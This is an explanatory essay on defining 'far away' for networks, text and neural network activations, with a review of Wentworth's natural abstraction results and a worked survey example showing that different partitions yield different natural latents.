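# Defining "far away" for data, networks and neural network internals without spatial structure

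## What is distance, and how does it help to summarise a system?

A summary of a large system keeps a few quantities and drops the rest. A weather report, for example, gives one temperature for a whole city and ignores the individual air molecules. A standard approach in physics is to keep whatever still makes a difference far away. Some researchers think that human concepts work the same way. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* that abstractions mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance.

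In physics, "far away" is defined by distance in space. Friendship networks, collections of documents and the internals of neural networks have no such space. Looking first at what space contributes in physical systems helps show what these other systems lack.

### Distances, graphs and metrics

In the widest sense, a distance is any rule for deciding which parts of a system are near and which are far. In mathematics, a *metric* is a stricter kind of distance. It is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C never exceeds the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The straight-line distance between towns is a metric. Driving time in a town with one-way streets is a usable distance in the wide sense but not a metric, because the trip out and the trip back can take different times.

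A *graph* is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them, such as people linked by friendships. The *hop distance* between two nodes is the smallest number of links on a path from one to the other, so a friend of a friend who is not also a friend is two hops away. If every link runs both ways and a path connects every pair of nodes, hop distance is a metric. Grids are special in that hop distance also stays close to ordinary distance. On a square grid, where each site links to the four sites beside it, hop distance is never shorter than the straight line and never more than about 1.41 times as long.

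### Measuring what one part tells about another

Besides a distance, a summary needs a measure of dependence. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another. In symbols,

$$I(X,Y) = S(X) + S(Y) - S(X,Y),$$

where $S$, the entropy, is the average number of bits needed to describe a variable, or a pair of variables taken together. For a fair coin and a perfect record of how it landed, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two unrelated fair coins it gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The more familiar correlation coefficient also measures dependence, but only between numbers. As Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, point out, it makes no sense to multiply "!" by "?", whereas mutual information applies to any symbols at all.

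A *Markov chain* is a random sequence in which the past affects the next state only through the present one. In snakes and ladders, for example, the odds for a counter's next square depend only on its current square, not on how it got there. A *Markov blanket* extends the idea from sequences to systems of any shape. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. In a Markov chain of bits, bits 4 and 8 form a blanket around bits 5 to 7, because once bits 4 and 8 are known, the bits between them carry no further information about the rest of the chain.

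*Coarse-graining* means replacing many detailed variables by fewer summary variables, as when a meteorologist replaces 24 hourly readings by one daily mean.

### Why little survives a long journey

Physical influence is local, meaning that things act directly only on what is right next to them. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) explains that, because of this, only nearest neighbours interact when physicists simulate a system on a lattice, a regular grid of sites. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) shows how sharply this restriction reduces the number of possible interaction terms. Take $N$ spins, tiny magnets that each point up or down. If any group of them may interact, there are $2^N$ terms. If at most $k$ spins may take part in one interaction, the number grows only like $N^k$. If the spins sit on a $d$-dimensional lattice and interact only with their neighbours,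 there are $Nd$ terms. For 81 spins on a 9 × 9 grid whose edges wrap around, the count falls from about 2.4 × 10²⁴ terms to 3,240 when $k = 2$ (counting pairs only), and to 162 when only neighbours interact.

The same essay concludes that closeness is a fact about which things can interact, whereas we usually suppose that things interact because they are close. If objects on the earth and on the moon could affect each other as easily as objects side by side, the notion of space would have no content. This idea could help us define distance for data without space, since interactions, or at least traces of them, may be available where coordinates are not.

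If influence travels only between neighbours, one part of a system can affect a distant part only through the parts in between, and each step adds noise. The simplest example is a line of bits. The first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later bit copies the one before it with probability 0.95 and takes the opposite value with probability 0.05. The correlation between neighbours is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Bits two steps apart agree if both copies succeed or both fail, which happens with probability 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, so their correlation is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81, or 0.9². Bits $d$ steps apart have correlation $0.9^d$.

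| Steps apart | Correlation | Chance that the bits agree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 56% | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 50.3% | 0.00002 |

Mutual information falls faster than correlation. At ten steps the correlation is still fairly high, but knowing one bit shortens the description of the other by less than a tenth of a bit. At fifty steps, a guess based on the first bit is barely better than chance.

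Lin and Tegmark prove that this is typical of Markov chains. If every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle, mutual information at long range shrinks by a constant factor per step. The factor is the square of the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, which measures how much of a departure from the long-run average survives one step. For the line of bits, the eigenvalue is 0.9, so at long range each step multiplies the mutual information by 0.81.

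The proviso matters because information can survive when it isn't met. Suppose every bit also has a colour, red or blue with equal chance at the start, and each copy reproduces the colour without error. A red state never leads to a blue one, so the proof no longer applies. Information about the first bit's value still fades as before, but the colour matches the starting colour after any number of steps. Total mutual information therefore levels off at one bit instead of falling to zero, and the colour is a good long-range summary of the line.

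A gas behaves in much the same way. Collisions scramble the positions and velocities of the molecules, so the details of one region soon provide no useful information about another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers chunks of gas at thermal equilibrium with plenty of room between them. All the chunks have the same temperature, and given that temperature their molecular states are independent of one another. Temperature therefore corresponds to the colour, and the molecular positions correspond to the bits. The regions of gas exchange energy until their temperatures match, rather than relying on error-free copying, and each contains so many molecules that its temperature can be determined almost exactly from its own state. The chunks need room between them because two chunks that touch also share the details of whatever is happening at their common boundary, which temperature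 alone would not account for.

Dependence does not always fade as quickly as it does along the line of bits. Physicists describe the usual case by a *correlation length*, the distance over which correlation drops to roughly a third (for the line of bits, about 9.5 steps). *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (Kadanoff, 2011) explains that near a critical point, such as the temperature above which a liquid and its vapour are no longer distinct, the correlation length grows without limit and correlation falls only as a power of distance. Under a power law, going from 10 steps to 20 removes the same fraction of the dependence as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so no particular length marks where "far" begins. Lin and Tegmark measured roughly power-law decay in English and French text, in a Bach partita and in a human chromosome. "Keep what matters far away" is therefore a more precise instruction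 for some systems than for others, even when everyone agrees on how to measure distance.

### How a grid decides what to average

In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff used locality to summarise a magnet. Applied to the 81 spins on the 9 × 9 grid, his method divides the grid into nine 3 × 3 blocks and gives each block a single new spin that points the way most of its nine old spins point, which *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) calls the dominant spin. This makes a smaller magnet with nine spins, three times as far apart. The strength of the interaction between the new spins is then chosen so that, as Wegner (2016) explains in *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff*, both magnets have the same magnetization and correlations at distances that are large compared with a block. The method deliberately discards the detail inside each block. On a larger lattice, the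 procedure can be repeated on the block spins. Physicists call the repeated version, in which they track how the interaction strengths change from one scale to the next, *renormalization*.

The grid determines which spins are grouped together in this procedure. Each 3 × 3 block has 12 links to the outside, three to each of the four blocks beside it and none to the other four. If the spins were instead assigned at random to nine blocks of nine, each block would have on average about 32 outside links, because few of its members would be neighbours. These links would be spread over all eight other blocks, with about four to each. Every block would then be next to nearly every other, so the small magnet would lose the locality that made the large one tractable. The block spins would also be worse summaries. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, so a majority vote among them gives some information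 about their region, while a vote among nine scattered spins gives little information about any particular place.

Square blocks avoid this. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* notes that in the simple block-spin scheme the blocks interact, to a very good approximation, only with their nearest neighbours. The summary therefore has the same kind of structure as the original system, so we can summarise it again.

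### Data without a grid

Most data that people want to summarise are not laid out on a lattice. *Network Renormalization* (Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to apply Kadanoff's method to networks and identifies the first step, choosing the blocks, as the source of the difficulty. On a regular lattice, length and neighbourhood make identical blocks easy to define. In a friendship network, one person may have three friends and another three thousand, and a few long-range links can bring distant parts of the network within a handful of hops of each other, so there is no obvious equivalent of the 3 × 3 square.

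A friendship network at least comes with links, and it is sparse, since each link involves only two people and most pairs have none. But sparsity is a much weaker property than having positions in space. According to *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, theories that limit only how many things interact at a time typically look nothing like the theories that describe the physical world, which also require the interacting things to be neighbours in some arrangement. A list of friendships records who interacts with whom, but there may be no way to arrange those people so that friends are always close together.

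Words in a text come in order, but there is no single correct way to measure the distance between them. In the sentence "The keys that the man in the grey coat lost are here", "keys" and "are" stand nine words apart, but they are close in a diagram of the sentence's grammar because they are subject and verb. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) reports measurements of mutual information against both distance in the sequence and distance in the syntax tree. Whole documents don't even have a given order, since a collection of news articles can be sorted by date, topic or author.

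The problem is especially clear in neural networks. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally for a given input, and software stores them in numbered lists. In an ordinary hidden layer the numbering is arbitrary. An engineer can swap unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, and the network will still compute exactly the same function. So there is no reason to average units 5 and 6 just because they are next to each other in the list.

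In all three cases someone has to choose what counts as near, and that choice determines which variables a summary groups together. Distance can be the number of hops between two nodes, how easily a random walk spreads from one to the other (diffusion), the strength of the correlation between two variables, or separation in time. Another option is to use many interchangeable samples in place of distant regions. In a neural network, distance can also be based on the layer and token position (the place in the input text) at which the network computes an activation, or on the geometric distance between sets of activations, each treated as a point in a high-dimensional space.

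## How does the theory of natural abstractions use distance?

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* starts from the fact that most observers are far from most of the things they think about. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of his work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. How each of the cat's hairs moves has no effect the mouse could predict, because noise quickly washes out such small influences. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would also matter to a bird or a dog. If distant observers all receive the same few facts about a thing, they will probably build their concepts from those facts. A *natural abstraction* is a summary that many different learners are expected to arrive at because the world is structured this way.

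Wentworth has formalized the idea mathematically several times since 2020. In the early versions the user has to specify what is far away, whereas the latest has the user divide the data into blocks instead.

### A list of nearby variables

*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) gives each variable $X_i$ a set of variables that count as nearby. Everything outside this set is far away. A summary $f(X_i)$ is good enough if it predicts the far-away variables as well as $X_i$ itself does:

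$$P(X_{\text{far}} \mid f(X_i)) = P(X_{\text{far}} \mid X_i).$$

The essay leaves open the choice of the nearby set, which "may vary by application". The set could be defined by position in space or time, or by Markov blankets in a *graphical model*, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose links show which variables depend on each other directly.

*Public Static* (2020) explains that the definition needs distance to fix in advance which questions an abstraction must answer. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes but still answers questions about routes. If answering some set of questions about a system were enough, anything would be an abstraction of anything, since we could always pick the questions it happens to answer. The definition instead requires the summary to answer questions about everything far away. On a computer chip, for example, the exact voltages in distant parts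 are roughly independent of each other once we know which binary digits the wires carry.

The same essay points out that abstraction in mathematics and programming does not need distance. The rest of a program interacts with a function only through the function's inputs and outputs, so there is a sharp boundary and no gradual loss of detail.

### An experiment on a network with built-in space

In 2021 Wentworth tested the idea on a simulated network of 50,000 variables. He linked neighbouring points in a plane into triangles, so nodes far apart in the plane were also many links apart. Each node's value was a randomly weighted sum of the values at the nodes feeding into it, plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. He then picked random neighbourhoods of about 110 nodes each and asked how many numbers are needed to summarise all the information one neighbourhood contains about another.

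In a network of this kind, the *covariance matrix* between the two neighbourhoods determines how many summary variables are needed. This matrix is a table of how strongly each node in one neighbourhood varies together with each node in the other. A standard calculation splits it into separate patterns and gives each a *singular value*, which measures its strength. One summary variable is needed for each pattern with a singular value above zero. Wentworth, in slides also called *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, lists the five largest values as roughly 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Rounding errors can produce small nonzero values, so he distrusted anything below about a hundred-millionth of the largest. That leaves three values, so about three numbers are enough to summarise more than a hundred variables.

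When he compared the same neighbourhood with a different distant one, he again needed about three numbers, and two of them were almost identical to two from the first comparison (correlations of about 0.996). He also checked whether the summary was just the neighbourhood's boundary, which is a Markov blanket and so always carries enough information. As he enlarged the neighbourhood, the boundary grew but the number of summary variables stayed the same.

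This supports the hypothesis for networks that resemble physical space, although Wentworth built that spatial structure into them. Covariance also depends on the scale of the variables, so a weak pattern can still be informative. Wentworth then tried random graphs, in which any two nodes may be linked and few are more than a handful of hops apart. The summaries needed about 10 or 12 variables, which is more than the two to four needed on the plane but still far fewer than 110. However, the summaries for different distant neighbourhoods matched only some of the time. This matters more than the larger number of variables, because the hypothesis relies on different observers needing the same summary.

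Wentworth hoped to extend the method to more realistic simulations by treating small regions as approximately linear. This failed for chaotic systems because a small region does not show which information chaos will erase. His next result also applies to chaotic systems.

### The Telephone Theorem

The Telephone Theorem takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Draw a Markov blanket $M_1$ around one part of a system, a larger blanket $M_2$ around that, and so on outwards. Anything that $M_3$ reveals about $M_1$ must have come through $M_2$, so the blankets form a Markov chain:

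$$M_1 \to M_2 \to M_3 \to \dots$$

According to the theorem, the information that these blankets carry about $M_1$ converges, so each blanket far enough out carries almost exactly the same information as the next.

Chan, Lang and Jenner give a formal proof, and its main idea is short. Each blanket gets its information about $M_1$ from the one before, so the mutual information $I(M_1,M_n)$ can never rise as $n$ grows. It also can't fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must level off, so the drops from one blanket to the next shrink towards zero. In a Markov chain, each drop has a simple meaning:

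$$I(M_1,M_n) - I(M_1,M_{n+1}) = I(M_1,M_n \mid M_{n+1}).$$

The right-hand side is the information $M_n$ gives about $M_1$ beyond what $M_{n+1}$ already gives. Once this is close to zero, the probabilities $P(M_1 \mid M_n)$ and $P(M_1 \mid M_{n+1})$ are nearly equal.

These probabilities are the summary. Wentworth calls the agreement between successive summaries a *deterministic constraint*, meaning a quantity that has the same value in both blankets. In the line of bits that copy their colour perfectly and their value with errors, each bit can serve as a blanket, and the colour is the constraint. For a sealed box of gas, we can use snapshots of all the molecules at successive times as the blankets. The constraints are then the conserved quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, which physicists also use to describe the gas.

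*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) explains that every sequence of blankets defines its own notion of "far away", under which two variables are far apart if many blankets lie between them. With the snapshots as blankets, "far" means much later in time. To measure a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, we would instead use layers of air around the toaster, so "far" would mean distant in space. The theorem applies to both choices and gives no reason to prefer either.

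It also doesn't limit the size of the surviving summary, though people sometimes assume it does. If every blanket is a perfect copy of the one before, all the information survives and the summary is as large as $M_1$. The summary is small only if something else shrinks it, such as noise that erases most of the detail.

The constraints also don't have to hold exactly at any finite step. Suppose that in the line of bits, the bits ten and eleven steps from the start are both 1. The probability that the first bit was 1 is 67.4% given only the nearer bit, and 65.7% given only the farther one. The difference between two such probabilities shrinks further along the line but never reaches zero. When copies multiply as they spread, as on a branching tree, information can survive indefinitely although every copy is noisy.

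### Can information cross a great distance in one hop?

One reader objected that information sometimes travels far in very few steps. Suppose someone photographed a star ten light-years away a century ago, and you look at the photograph today. The information has travelled for 110 years but in only two steps, from the star to the photograph and from the photograph to you. If noise builds up with each step, counting only two steps here seems wrong.

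Wentworth replied that each hop contains many smaller steps. The light had to travel for years through mostly empty space, where something could have absorbed or scattered it, and the photograph had to last a hundred years without fading or burning. We see a single hop because each step lost almost no information and kept it in the same form.

I think this reply is right about physical systems, where the intermediate steps happen whether or not anyone records them.

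A dataset may record only the two ends of a chain through which information passed. In a graph of academic citations, a 2020 paper that cites a 1920 paper is one hop away from it, because the graph omits the century of printing and storage in between. The number of hops in such a graph is therefore a poor measure of how many chances there were for information to be lost.

### Resampling until only shared information is left

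Wentworth then looked for a summary that would not depend on the choice of blankets. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* proposes a procedure that starts with a value for every variable. Each step picks one variable at random and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. The question is what can still be learned about the starting values from the final ones after many steps. Statisticians call essentially the same procedure *Gibbs sampling*.

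If a written record of a coin flip is always correct, the result survives forever, because we can restore either the flip or the record from the other whenever we discard one. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each round of redrawing both has a roughly 20% chance of losing the original result, and after 100 rounds almost no information about it is left. A gear's rotation speed survives for the same reason as the coin flip with a perfect record. We can determine the speed from any small patch of metal, so the other patches preserve it when we redraw one.

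This suggests why one summary might work for every sequence of blankets. Information that passes through many blankets must be available from each of them. If the blankets don't overlap, redrawing one variable changes at most one blanket, and the information it held can be recovered from the others. So information that passes through some sequence of blankets should also survive resampling.

However, Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch this argument without formalising it, and they are not certain that anyone can prove the claim. They also report that Wentworth now considers one of the essay's supporting proofs incorrect. That proof was meant to show that variables still interact only with their neighbours once we know the surviving information.

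Another difficulty is that resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values in a finite system where every combination of values is possible. The essay illustrates this with $n$ noisy measurements of a stick. Their average drifts a little in each round, and after many more than $n$ rounds it contains no information about its starting value. The average therefore works as a summary only for a limited number of rounds, which grows with the number of measurements.

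Resampling uses no distance, but its result depends on what counts as one variable. If a dataset lists every variable twice, resampling either copy restores its value from the other, so all the information survives, however trivial it is. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest resampling several variables at once, so that only information present in many places remains, but someone then has to decide how many variables to resample together.

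### The Lightcone Theorem

The results so far apply after infinitely many steps, but *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) gives an exact result for the same resampling procedure after a fixed number of rounds. The variables form a graph in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. Each round redraws some of the variables, no two of them neighbours, using the values of their neighbours. After $T$ rounds, any sets of variables at least $2T$ links apart are independent given the starting values.

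This is because influence spreads by at most one link per round. After five rounds, a variable can depend only on starting values and random draws within five links of it. Two variables ten links apart therefore have no random draws in common. They may share a starting value halfway between them, but the theorem takes the starting values as known.

Distance here is the smallest number of hops between two nodes in the graphical model, so we need to know the graph. The graph must also have nodes that are far enough apart. If no two nodes are more than six hops apart, the theorem doesn't apply to separate regions after more than three rounds.

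The starting values are not yet a useful summary, since there are as many of them as there are variables. Wentworth's next step was to keep only the part that still affects the final values, but he left open how to approximate this part and store it efficiently. A reader also pointed out that we can draw the boundaries of the far-apart regions however we like. Wentworth hoped that different boundaries would give approximately the same summary when $T$ is large enough, but the theorem does not prove this.

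### Removing the most informative variables first

Another of Wentworth's proposals requires a target variable $Y$ that we want to know about, but no graph. It starts with all the other variables and removes the one whose removal most reduces the information the rest carry about $Y$. It repeats this step until no variables are left.

The removals together can't lose more information about $Y$ than the entropy of $Y$. If $Y$ is a single bit and there are 1,000 variables, at least one removal loses 0.001 bits or less. We always remove the variable whose removal loses the most information, so removing any other variable at that point would also have lost at most 0.001 bits. Apart from that small amount, the information the remaining variables contain about $Y$ doesn't depend on any one of them.

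The hope is that interesting abstractions appear at such points, but there may be no information about $Y$ left by then. If one variable records $Y$ perfectly and the other 999 are pure noise, the first removal takes away the whole bit, and later removals lose nothing more.

### Natural latents use blocks instead of distance

Wentworth and Lorell removed distance from the definition altogether. They start with data that someone has already divided into blocks $X_1, \dots, X_n$, where a block is a group of variables treated as one unit. A *latent* $\Lambda$ is a variable that we don't observe directly and use to explain the ones we do. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that the blocks are independent of each other once we know the latent:

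$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* means that each block alone is enough to determine the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_i(X_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In practice, redundancy usually holds only approximately, so the requirement becomes $S(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon$. Someone who knows any one block then needs at most $\varepsilon$ more bits on average to describe the latent. The temperature of well-separated chunks of gas meets both conditions, as the previous section described.

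The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. To see why, suppose $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy. Given $\Lambda$, the blocks $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. But $\Lambda'$ can be computed from either block, so the two results must always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value given $\Lambda$. Two natural latents over the same blocks therefore determine each other, and so contain the same information.

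Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. If Alice's is also redundant, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, and in this sense her concept can be translated into his.

They also show that no other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$, or he could use $X_2$ for the same reason. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each block alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. The theorems hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. They don't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and for many divisions of data none does.

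All of this assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into $X_1$ and $X_2$, which Wentworth and Lorell call a crucial assumption. They usually picture the blocks as separated in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't require that separation.

Distance still helps explain why a natural latent might exist. In the line of coloured bits, let one block be bits 1 to 10 and the other bits 11 to 20. Each block reveals the colour, but even when we know the colour, the blocks share 0.71 bits of information, because bit 11 is a copy of bit 10. The colour therefore fails the mediation condition. If the second block is bits 60 to 69 instead, the shared information falls to about 0.00002 bits, and the colour is very nearly a natural latent.

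When data has no spatial structure, the agents have to find such a division another way. If Alice divides a collection of news articles by date and Bob divides it by topic, they don't have the same $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the theorem no longer guarantees that her latent is a function of his.

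## Can two notions of distance give different abstractions of the same data?

Yes, two people can agree on every probability in a dataset, apply the definition of a natural latent correctly, and still get summaries with no information in common because they started with different distances. An invented survey, small enough to check by hand, shows how.

### Two cities and two professions

An interviewer questions 100 people, 25 nurses and 25 teachers in each of two cities, Lyon and Nantes. She asks each person whether it rained in their city yesterday and whether their profession got a pay rise this year. Four hidden bits determine the true answers. Bits $a_1$ and $a_2$ encode whether it rained in Lyon and in Nantes, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ encode whether nurses and teachers got a rise. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The interviewer records each answer wrongly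 with probability 0.2, so each person's record holds a noisy copy of one city bit and one profession bit.

Suppose distance is the number of hops in a friendship network, and all friendships are within cities. The two cities are then far apart, so the two blocks are the 50 records from Lyon, $X_L$, and the 50 from Nantes, $X_N$. Lyon's answers about rain don't help predict anything in Nantes. But each block contains answers about pay from 25 nurses and 25 teachers, so $(b_1, b_2)$ is the obvious candidate for a natural latent.

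Mediation holds exactly. Once we know both pay bits, all that remains uncertain in the Lyon block is Lyon's rain and the interviewer's slips there, and neither has anything to do with Nantes:

$$P(X_L, X_N \mid b_1, b_2) = P(X_L \mid b_1, b_2)\,P(X_N \mid b_1, b_2).$$

For redundancy, each block alone has to reveal both pay bits. We can estimate $b_1$ from one city by a majority vote of its 25 nurses. The vote goes wrong only if the interviewer wrote down at least 13 of the 25 answers incorrectly, which has probability

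$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{25-k} \approx 0.00037,$$

or about 0.04%. Someone who knows only which side won the nurses' vote and the teachers' vote needs about 0.0095 more bits on average to describe $(b_1, b_2)$. Someone who sees the full counts needs only 0.0034, because a 20–5 result is far more trustworthy than 13–12. Either way redundancy very nearly holds. The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell then limits how different anyone else's summary can be: any latent that makes the two cities exactly independent must determine the pay bits to within twice the redundancy error, here about 0.007 bits.

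If we instead measure distance by how similarly people write about their work, the blocks are the two professions, because nurses write about wards and teachers about lessons. Each block contains 25 answers about rain in Lyon and 25 about rain in Nantes. The same calculation, with the letters exchanged, shows that $(a_1, a_2)$ is the natural latent.

The four coins are independent, so the mutual information between the two latents is zero. Knowing who got a pay rise doesn't help predict where it rained.

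### Other ways to divide the same people

A *partition* is a way of dividing all the variables into blocks. Grouping by city and grouping by profession are two of the many ways to partition the 100 records.

Treating each person as a separate block gives no natural latent, because each answer is wrong a fifth of the time and so no single record can determine a hidden bit. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same difficulty with three flips of a coin of unknown bias. One flip gives too little information about the bias, but with two batches of 500 flips, each batch gives a good estimate.

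More data per person would not solve this problem. A nurse in Lyon and a teacher in Nantes share neither a city nor a profession, so their records are independent. Any latent that could be read from either record would therefore have to be a constant. But a constant can't explain why two Lyon nurses tend to give the same answers (their records share about 0.19 bits). For the same reason, there is no natural latent over the four city-profession groups, even though 25 people are enough to determine one bit.

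A third split into two blocks gives yet another natural latent, made up of all four hidden bits. Each half contains 12 or 13 people from each of the four groups, chosen so that it has 25 answers about every bit.

| Blocks | Natural latent | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cities | $(b_1, b_2)$ | 0.0034 |
| Two professions | $(a_1, a_2)$ | 0.0034 |
| Two mixed halves | $(a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2)$ | 0.0068 |
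| Four city-profession groups | none | |
| 100 individuals | none | |

In the three cases with two blocks, the latent includes a bit if both blocks contain plenty of answers about it, and excludes the bit if all those answers are in one block.

### Changing the variables

The survey regroups variables without altering them, but *Natural Abstractions* raises a related objection in which the variables change. Two particles on a line are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so each position reveals the sign of the other. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, but the redundant information is gone in those coordinates.

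If the noise is normally distributed, switching from the particles' positions to their centre of mass and separation removes the shared information completely. Suppose a coin toss places both particles near +5 or both near −5, and each then shifts by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Given the coin, the positions are independent, and the coin can be read from either position almost without error, so it is a natural latent that carries one bit. The centre of mass is the coin's value plus the average of the two shifts, and the separation is the difference between the shifts. Because the shifts are normally distributed with equal variance, their average and difference are independent, so the centre of mass and the separation share no information. The coin can still be read from the centre of mass but not from the separation, so it is no longer redundant, and the only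 natural latent over the new variables is a constant.

Wentworth replied in the comments that the local causal structure of the universe gives "a very strong preferred way" to slice it up. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix five far-apart patches of spacetime, and that an agent's stream of sensory data won't normally mix them either. We can still choose how to describe what is inside each patch, but he considers this choice harmless. He is right about natural latents, because their two conditions compare whole blocks. For example, converting one chunk of gas's temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change what we can infer from it about another chunk.

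One of the critique's authors was not convinced. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it seems reasonable, yet this change of description doesn't split into separate changes within small patches. Small local changes can also add up to a global one. For example, in a line of 100 bits, the second bit can be replaced with 1 if it differs from the first and 0 if it doesn't, then the third can be compared with the new second and replaced in the same way, and so on. Each step involves only two neighbours, but after 99 steps the last bit is 1 exactly when the original line had an odd number of ones.

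Wentworth's reply is more persuasive when we consider what the surroundings respond to. If the two particles are atoms in one molecule, they are in the same small patch, so the change of coordinates happens inside a block. If they are in different laboratories, each laboratory's instruments respond to the particle there, and nothing nearby responds to the centre of mass. Astronomers find the centre of mass of a planet and its star convenient for calculation, but Wentworth is making a stronger claim about which variables agents will encounter.

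### Records of a spatial world

City and profession are symmetrical in the survey's causal structure, so the reply alone doesn't settle this case in favour of the cities, even though the people surveyed live in physical space. In a graph that links each hidden bit to every record it influences, a Lyon nurse is two links from a Lyon teacher, through the rain in Lyon, and two links from a Nantes nurse, through the nurses' pay. To prefer one grouping, we need a fact from outside the graph, such as where people live.

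Sometimes we have home addresses and can require each block to be a region of space. The pay bits are then what Lyon and Nantes have in common. Many datasets don't include addresses, though, and someone with only anonymous survey forms and samples of work-related writing can find the professions but not the cities. Even addresses don't fully settle the question. If we split Lyon into two districts, each with its share of nurses and teachers, both districts have the same rain, so the summary includes the weather again. Addresses show which people are close together, but someone still has to decide how large the blocks are and which pair of them to compare.

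So the reply applies to records only to the extent that they preserve the local structure of the events they describe. A news archive or a table of survey answers may preserve very little of that structure.

### Can both abstractions be right?

A natural response is to accept both. Anyone can check from the survey that the pay bits are a natural latent over the two cities, and can check the corresponding statement about rain and professions. The two statements are compatible because each concerns a different partition.

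Wentworth and Lorell give an example from physics, in which two gas-filled pistons push against each other. Near equilibrium, both have the same pressure but may have different temperatures and densities. The natural latent between the two pistons is the pressure alone, but the natural latent between separate chunks of gas inside one piston is the temperature, pressure and density together. Temperature is still an objective property of the gas, even though it belongs to only one of these latents.

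*Abstractions are not Natural* argues for a different position, closer to the view that abstractions follow from what someone wants. Its example is a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black or white pixels. One player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white rim around a black 4 × 4 centre. If both have to use short programs, then according to the essay the first should form the categories "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "centre". If the starting pixels are independent random colours, neither pair of categories describes any pattern in them, so the categories come only from the goals. Both latents in the survey, by contrast, describe dependence that is in the data regardless of anyone's goals.

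Wentworth replied to that essay that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that narrower or less capable agents use subsets of it. He would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if agents with fairly general capabilities failed to converge because they had different goals. He could therefore accept the survey, because rain and pay would both belong to the set and a sufficiently capable agent could use both. This is weaker agreement than if everybody started with the same summary, and it doesn't explain how an agent finds the partitions that reveal the rest of the set.

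Some abstractions also depend less on the partition than others. Suppose the survey has a third question, about whether the national football team won last night, and a fifth coin $c$ fixes the true answer for everyone. The natural latent over cities becomes $(b_1, b_2, c)$ and the one over professions becomes $(a_1, a_2, c)$. Of all these bits, only $c$ could be learned by all four kinds of restricted observer (those who meet only people from Lyon, only people from Nantes, only nurses or only teachers), so it is the safest choice for a concept that people with very different experience can share.

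Wentworth and Lorell appeal to robustness of this kind when discussing what the word "dog" refers to. We can group animals by genome, or by face, fur and bark, and get a cluster of dogs either way. A reader objected that anyone who knows to look at fur and bark already knows a lot about dogs, so the argument only replaces a choice of objects with a choice of properties.

The survey has a similar problem. If we split the 100 people in half at random, both halves will nearly always contain many answers about every bit. Rain, pay and football all survive almost every split, so counting the splits doesn't single out football. Football stands out only if we give weight to the partitions by city and by profession, and we need a reason for choosing those.

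### When must two partitions agree?

The theorems about natural latents compare latents over the same blocks, but they also imply some agreement between different partitions. Suppose a latent is natural over many small blocks, and we merge these into fewer, larger ones, keeping at least two. The larger blocks are independent given the latent because the smaller ones were, and each larger block determines the latent because it contains a smaller one that does. So the latent is still natural, and neither approximation error grows. Since natural latents over the same blocks determine each other, any natural latent over the larger blocks carries the same information as the original.

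Two partitions must therefore agree if we can build both by merging the blocks of a finer partition that has its own natural latent. This helps explain why, as Wentworth and Lorell note, many different choices of well-separated chunks of gas lead to about the same latent. If temperature is natural over a hundred chunks taken singly, it is natural however we group them. In the survey, the blocks we would merge to build both the cities and the professions are the four city-profession groups. These have no natural latent, so the two partitions need not agree.

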